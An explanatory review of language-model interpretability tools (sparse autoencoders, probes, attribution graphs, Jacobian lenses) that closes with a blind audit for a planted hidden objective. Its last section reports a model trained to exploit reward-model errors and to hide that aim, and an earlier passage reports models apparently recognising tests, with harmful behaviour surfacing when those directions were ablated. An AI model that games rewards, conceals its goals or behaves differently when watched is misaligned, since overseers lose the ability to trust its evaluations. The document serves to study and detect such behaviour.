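| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bridge | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| near | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oakland | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The label "bridges" scores 0.95 and "cities" scores −0.09.

A label's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. Bills and colleagues mixed the passages that most strongly activated a neuron with random text. A feature is nearly always inactive on random text, so a vague label can score well just by separating large activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activations, which is a stricter test of the label.

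Predicting activations word by word is also expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing it for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues replaced the prediction with cheaper yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the judge reads a passage and decides whether it contains a word that activates the feature. In "fuzzing", the judge reads a passage with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature.

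Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, improved the descriptions themselves in 2024. They generated several descriptions of each neuron from different sets of examples, kept those that scored best, and fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on them. The fine-tuned model writes descriptions at low cost, and a second specialised model scores them.

A dictionary can have a high average label score and still be useless. Researchers at Google DeepMind imagined an SAE in which nearly every feature fires on one particular pair of words, while a couple of thousand others copy the activation vector. Its average label score would be excellent, but the features that reconstruct the activations would not help anyone understand the model. The researchers recommend giving more weight in the average to features that fire often.

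A deeper limitation is that a label describes when a feature fires, not what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both fire on "green" and both raise the probability of green-related words. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other did not change that answer but did matter when the question was about green's hex value, because this feature mostly feeds features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web design.

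The Anthropic team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of such lookalikes and asked it to pick out the feature that would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the top activating examples alone. The score improved to 0.381 when Claude also saw the later features that each candidate feeds into, and to 0.355 when it saw the output words as well. The usual label was therefore hardly better than guessing for this purpose, and Claude still made many mistakes with all the information. The sample was small, and the team had picked the groups for being confusing.

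### Dictionaries, code, feature pages and a benchmark

Training an SAE takes expensive hardware and some skill. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to train each single-layer dictionary. At that rate, training one for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small open models, would take 13 days on one A100 before any research could start. Researchers responded by training dictionaries once and releasing them for free.

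| Resource | Who runs it | What it contains | What it saves a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | More than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models | Training a dictionary |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models | The same, for newer models and for chat |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom and other volunteers | Code that trains SAEs and loads published ones | Writing a training program and converting files |
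| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Web pages for individual features, with labels and examples | Running any code at all |
| SAEBench (2025) | A group of 15 from several organisations | Eight kinds of test, and a public browser of results | Building an evaluation |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these libraries. It covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes dictionaries that span several layers at once. Few university groups could have built it. The team says it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, as quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary for a base model also comes in a version adapted to the chat model. This matters for research on refusals and jailbreaks.

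These resources can be used together. Google put the Gemma Scope 2 files on Hugging Face and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, and the instructions in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* show how to load a dictionary through SAELens in a few lines of code. SAELens uses hook names from TransformerLens, which Bloom had helped to write, to identify where an SAE belongs in a model. A student can therefore type a sentence into Neuronpedia, see which features activate, form a guess, and test it the same afternoon on a rented machine.

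The people overlap as well. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led *SAEBench* (2025), and different members of the group wrote the individual tests. David Chanin worked on the one for feature absorption, a fault he had helped identify. Lin built the results browser, and Bloom worked on the infrastructure. The supervisors were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Sam Marks of Anthropic, who soon disagreed in public about what SAEs are good for.

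The benchmark measures, among other things, how faithfully an SAE reconstructs activations, how well language models can label its features, whether single features match known concepts, and whether changing features can edit one fact about a city without affecting others. It gave designers of new SAEs scores to improve, which is useful only if better scores mean better SAEs.

### Features that fall silent

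The sparsity penalty can favour a dictionary that misrepresents the model's features. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Both are present on the word "short". A dictionary with a feature for each direction activates both, for a penalty of 2$\lambda$. A different dictionary has a single feature for "short" that points diagonally between the two directions. It reconstructs the same activation with that one feature at strength 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41$\lambda$. In this dictionary, the "begins with S" feature does not activate on "short", although it activates on other words that begin with S.

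This is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it with this kind of spelling task on the Gemma Scope SAEs. First letters are convenient because anyone can check them. For each letter, the researchers trained a classifier to detect it using only one SAE feature, then another using two, and so on. A second feature made little difference for N but clearly improved the classifier for L, so the SAE had split L between two features. The researchers then looked for words where none of the letter's main features activated and some other feature carried the information instead.

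Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, even though people had generally regarded these as better. It is also hard to spot from labels. A feature labelled "begins with S" does fire on words that begin with S, and only someone who checks such words one by one will notice the ones it misses. These gaps are harmless for first letters, but a monitor built on a feature for something such as deception might have similar gaps.

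The Matryoshka SAE, a newer design, trains nested dictionaries in which the first features must also reconstruct the activation on their own. The Google DeepMind team thought this design had made substantial progress on absorption. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed absorption among the failures of SAEs, along with dead features, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed used in training.

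### SAE features against a linear probe

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful outside interpretability. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safeguards. The usual tool for this is a linear probe trained on the full activation vector.

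The researchers expected the probe to perform better on familiar data, since it learns from labelled examples and an SAE does not. But they thought a classifier built on a few SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. If the features represented real concepts, the classifier would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set.

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for testing on unfamiliar data. The training requests came from two public collections, one of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The test used other collections and jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous question and asks only for synonyms.

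The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data, while the best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers using five or more features closed most of the gap. They were almost perfect on familiar data, but their performance dropped more than the probe's on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what had been predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. A probe trained on the SAE's output did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations, so some of the loss came from the reconstruction itself.

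Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on a wide range of datasets, though the two studies are not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. SAE features beat conventional methods only occasionally, mainly when many labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes being misled by early successes that disappeared whenever they looked harder for a good conventional method. Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE features at detecting deception. However, an Anthropic group found SAEs slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when it took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text.

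The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in an unplanned way, by exposing a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so any classifier could have relied on question marks instead of harmfulness. The team removed this and other accidental differences. This also improved the data for the linear probe, which made the comparison harder for the SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scored highest.

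The MIB benchmark later supported the same conclusion, as plain neurons isolated known concepts better than SAE features did. Google DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority.

### Good scores on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it should find no features worth labelling. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training an SAE on their one-layer model with its weights shuffled. The SAE mostly found features for single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

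Heap and colleagues repeated the check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that the vectors did not identify the words. For every SAE, they had Llama-3.1-70B label 100 sampled features and scored the labels by fuzzing.

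Training made a visible difference in the small models, but in the large ones the scores for trained and random networks were often close, and only the control fell to about chance. Reconstruction scores were similar too. A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation every time, so a feature that fires on one word can be easy to label.

The features that SAEs found in trained and random models did differ in kind, but the label score did not detect the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later features are more abstract, while in random models it stayed low. A label that predicts activations well is therefore good evidence about when a feature fires, but little evidence about whether training produced it.

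Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead. They first used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another popular design recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

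They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with feature directions constrained to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs came within a few points of normal ones on standard tests, such as 0.88 against 0.90 for labels and 0.79 against 0.85 for variance explained. They sometimes did better at editing facts.

The rule that kept directions "close" to their starting points, however, allowed each to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular, that is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target unrelated to the starting point. (Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0.) With directions completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 with normal training, so normal training clearly achieves something. More worryingly,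 fixed random directions scored 0.70 at matching single features to concepts, the same as a fully trained SAE. With 73,728 features to choose from, one of them will probably fit by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself.

### Replies and remaining uses

Marks thought the Google DeepMind team had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier built on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He therefore thought the failure revealed more about what interpretability can contribute to that task than about SAEs. Another commenter objected that the model may represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it. An SAE that found the model's version would do worse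 on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but would be a better guide to what the model will do. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict whether the model refuses.

Nanda's team replied that the probe result was one of several reasons they had changed their minds. Attempts at other practical tasks had also failed, and they argued that it should not be so hard to find uses for SAEs if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. This argument seems right when applied to the larger hope that SAEs would list everything a model represents. Marks largely conceded that anyone who had relied on that hope had "a big update to make".

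His own, more modest hope was that SAEs would help when people want a model to ignore a cue but have no examples that separate it from the thing they care about. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to guess professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together. Marks and his colleagues used SAE features to find and remove gender information from the classifier, without any data that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had looked. Researchers disagree about whether harder cases come up in practice.

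Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov defend steering with SAEs in a 2025 paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. The lookalike features for "green" suggest why selection matters.

By 2026 most of the remaining uses of SAEs were exploratory. After stepping back from basic research on SAEs, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for studying jailbreaks, hallucinations and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes the usual routine at the company. Researchers find a conversation where a model behaved worryingly, look up which features were active, and follow the interesting ones, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They may then use those features to monitor other conversations.

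Applying an SAE to every token produces too much to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply gives 25,000 feature activations, many of them for grammar or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave about 50 features to read per turn.

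In one test conversation, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones, which often contain the turn's exact words.

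## Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens

An SAE identifies the features that are active at one point in a model, but not how one feature leads to another or to the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those connections. It produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others, and by how much, on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

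### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

The features in these graphs come from transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer's neurons. With an SAE on each side of the layer, a researcher tracing one feature's influence on another would still have to account for those neurons, whose response to a change depends on the rest of the input.

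Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

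Training reduces the gap between predicted and real outputs, summed over all layers, together with a penalty on active features.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them all with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it hides the chain if the original model does pass the signal along one.

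The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Replacing every MLP layer's output with a CLT's predictions produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

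For each prompt, they therefore build a corrected version called the local replacement model. It adds back the exact error of every prediction and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Its activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

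### Edge weights and pruning

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens of the prompt and from the error corrections. A source feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} (d_s^\ell)^\top J_{\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

to a target feature $t$. Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The sum covers the layers between the two. $J_{\ell \to t}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change, which relates a small change in the residual stream where the source writes to the resulting change where the target reads. It counts only paths through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, because paths through other features have edges of their own.

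Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature. The edge between them therefore has a weight of 2. If a "state" feature adds 0.6 and an error node subtracts 0.1, the total input is 2.5. This exceeds the "Texas" feature's threshold of 1, so the feature activates at 2.5. An experimenter can use the graph to predict that changing "Dallas" from 4 to −4 would lower the total to −1.5 and make "Texas" inactive.

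Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to predict. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace an influence back past an error node.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $P$. Its square gives the influence along two-step paths, its cube along three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence of each node on each other is

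$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

If "Texas" gets 80 per cent of its input from "Dallas", and "Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.4 on "Austin" through "Texas". Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. By default, it removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

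Even after pruning, an attribution graph is hard to read, so researchers label its features and sort them by hand into groups called supernodes. For instance, they group three features for "digital" in different contexts when it only matters that the word starts with D. The team tried to automate this step, but found no method that covered all the groupings it needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step operates alongside this path.

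The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

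They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" group on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer.

Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence for the graph. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and generally reported the one with the largest effect. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answer.

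An addition problem shows how coarse the explanations can be. For 36 + 59, the graph combines one path for the last digit with others for the approximate size of the sum to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model's output was 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the output was 91.

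In a broader check, researchers ablated features and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores from the graphs, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. A long chain in a graph therefore needs more checking than a single edge.

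### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are all successes.

Attention causes the most serious failures. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally". It omits the essential step, in which an induction head finds "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. Researchers had already explained this step in much smaller models with older methods.

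The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers looked further and found three features that fire on correct options, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

In other cases, there are too many error nodes to trace a behaviour. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invented an answer about an unfamiliar person,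 a researcher would have to know why those features were inactive.

Feature splitting affects transcoders as well as SAEs. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none.

### circuit-tracer and the Landscape report

Anthropic's two papers had 27 authors and relied on a private model. Michael Hanna, who had earlier developed EAP-IG, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the first widely used public version, the circuit-tracer library, in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced the project as a collaboration with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

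*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that computes an attribution graph from one prompt, displays it and runs interventions. The library builds on TransformerLens and works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The smallest set-up runs on a free Google Colab machine, and people can use it on Neuronpedia without writing code.

Hanna and colleagues used the library to reproduce the Dallas result on Gemma-2 2B, with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their activations on the Oakland prompt. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.44 to 0.09 and raised that of "Sacramento" to 0.30. They also repeated an experiment on language. When they suppressed the "Spanish" features, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

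In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared their experiences in a joint report on the circuits research landscape, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. EleutherAI had written its own library, and Goodfire had built a private version to study how GPT-2 completes a range of years. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The groups reproduced many of the original findings, but the mechanisms they found in small open models were less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and some graphs had too many error nodes to be useful.

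They also used the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes, to test which transcoders gave the best graphs. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders of the same total size, but per-layer transcoders, which take less compute, were still useful. Adding a direct linear connection to each per-layer transcoder improved its predictions without clearly improving its graphs. Training a set of transcoders to imitate GPT-2's final output reduced the KL divergence between the two models' outputs from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

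The Landscape report also revisited addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show no helix, only separate features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The participants concluded that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Each graph also traces only one calculation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding the general method for $x + y$ requires looking across many related prompts.

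### Attention, neurons and CLT-Forge

Later groups changed the parts of the method that had worked worst. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention in 2025. OpenMOSS, a research group, trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas example in which attention has its own nodes. Selecting one of these nodes shows which features made the model attend where it did.

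Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed plain neurons with weak activations removed, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether transcoders are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. This avoids having to train a substitute that may not work like the original. The finding fits Cammarata's later argument that neurons are usable units after all.

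Training is the main obstacle for those who still want CLTs. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes, according to the Landscape report. CLT-Forge, a library by ten researchers including Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto and Bernhard Schölkopf, compresses the stored activations to between a quarter and a twelfth of their size. Jin and Harrasse report in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that this lowers reconstruction quality by 2 to 3 per cent. The group trained a CLT with 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B by splitting the features over eight graphics processors. The library also writes feature labels and draws the graphs.

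The same researchers used CLTs to test whether language models process other languages through English. They trained four GPT-2 models on text in five languages, with the share of English ranging from 20 to 90 per cent, and measured how evenly each feature's activation was spread across the languages. Features in the middle layers were the most multilingual in all four models, so this pattern does not depend on English dominating the training data. A Llama model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern, but a four-layer model trained on simple stories did not.

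### Reading a middle layer in words

Attribution graphs require a trained substitute for much of the model, and then hours of labelling. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that takes less work, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens reads the model's intermediate results directly but does not trace connections.

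The Jacobian lens improves on an older technique, the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the model's last matrix to get a ranking of words. The logit lens works well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction.

The J-lens first translates the activation into the form it would have at the end. For a layer $\ell$, the translation matrix is

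$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change at position $t$ in that layer on the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The ranking of words is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

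where $W_U$ is the model's last matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

Averaging over prompts separates a concept from how a particular prompt uses it. For example, a direction might represent spiders. On a prompt about how many legs the animal has, adding a little of this direction raises the logit of "eight" by 0.9 and that of "spider" by 0.1. On two prompts where the model might name the animal, it raises the logit of "spider" by 0.6 and 0.5 and does not change that of "eight". The average increases are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the lens decodes the direction as "spider", even on the prompt about legs.

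### Spiders, ants and the rest of the activation

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

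On 50 such two-step questions, with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at those layers, and that the swap did not work just because the "spider" direction already contained some "eight".

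The lens directions affect the model's answers far more than their share of the variance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied them. The part of these representations that a few lens directions could reproduce held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from re-creating the concept along the lens directions, swapping it worked on 6 per cent.

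Other tasks hardly used these directions. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to the global workspace, which a theory from neuroscience describes as a small store of information that many processes in the brain can read. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

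The comparison is more speculative than the experiments. The researchers tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping one item for another each time, and only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers outside the supposed workspace or the lens has the wrong directions for them. The basic lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

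Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens while a model was being evaluated, even when its written output mentioned no suspicion. Ablating the directions for these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This matters for safety work because a model's good behaviour in a test may depend partly on recognising that it is being tested.

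### Replications, the R-lens and the J++ lens

Anthropic released the lens's code, and Neuronpedia soon offered ready-made lenses for open models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) reports an outside replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and calls the lens useful, though limited, for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. A commenter on the review pointed out that the lens finds the variables in a computation but not the circuit that computes them, which attribution graphs are meant to identify.

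*J-Lens* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens also did worse in five further tests, one of which gave it more data. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the results are a reason to check the J-lens before using it on small models, but only weak evidence about large ones.

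*R-lens* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes the noise in early layers to errors that build up as the Jacobian is calculated backwards through the model. To address this, the R-lens keeps the averaging but changes three rules in the backward calculation, following an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, splits the credit between signals that multiply each other instead of giving each the full amount, and simplifies the neurons' nonlinear function.

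A numerical example illustrates the third change. Many current models use the function $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $z = -2$, $\sigma(z)$ is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The ordinary gradient there is −0.09, and multiplying it by the input estimates the neuron's output as +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens instead uses $\sigma(z)$ as the rate of change, so its estimate is −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, which matches the output.

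The R-lens team compared the lenses on five kinds of prompt: two-step questions, questions in other languages, passages that hint at an unnamed concept, misspelt words and rhyming couplets. A lens succeeded at a layer if the expected word was among its top ten. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models but did better on all the others, and its lead was greatest on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. When one model was asked for the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14.

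A lens could score highly on this test just by showing associations, since "sushi" suggests Japan whether or not a question requires it. The team therefore ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, which is better evidence that the R-lens finds something the model uses. Both tests require researchers to know the right word beforehand, which they would not in a real investigation.

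In October, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described the J++ lens in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The J-lens gives every position in the text equal weight in its average, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens's backward rules and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the J-lens without changing the rest of their code.

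## Blind tests in which teams search for a planted objective

When researchers use a tool such as the Jacobian lens in a real investigation, they can't easily tell whether a plausible finding is right, or what it leaves out. A blind test gets around this by having one group plant something in a model and another look for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test, in which three of four teams found the planted objective.

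### A model that wants a high score

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that imitates how human judges score replies. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's red team, the group that planted the objective, invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

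The red team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 reward-model mistakes through documents that another model had written, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held back the other five to check whether the model had learned a general aim or just 47 separate habits. The model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. Because these behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believes reward models score them highly, the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores. The model also stated this aim when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so they trained it not to reveal its reasons.

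### What the four teams did

All the teams could investigate the model, but one was not allowed to see a sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

Ordinary conversation revealed many of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them. When auditors asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. In some of the continuations, the model mentioned that it should avoid talking about reward models.

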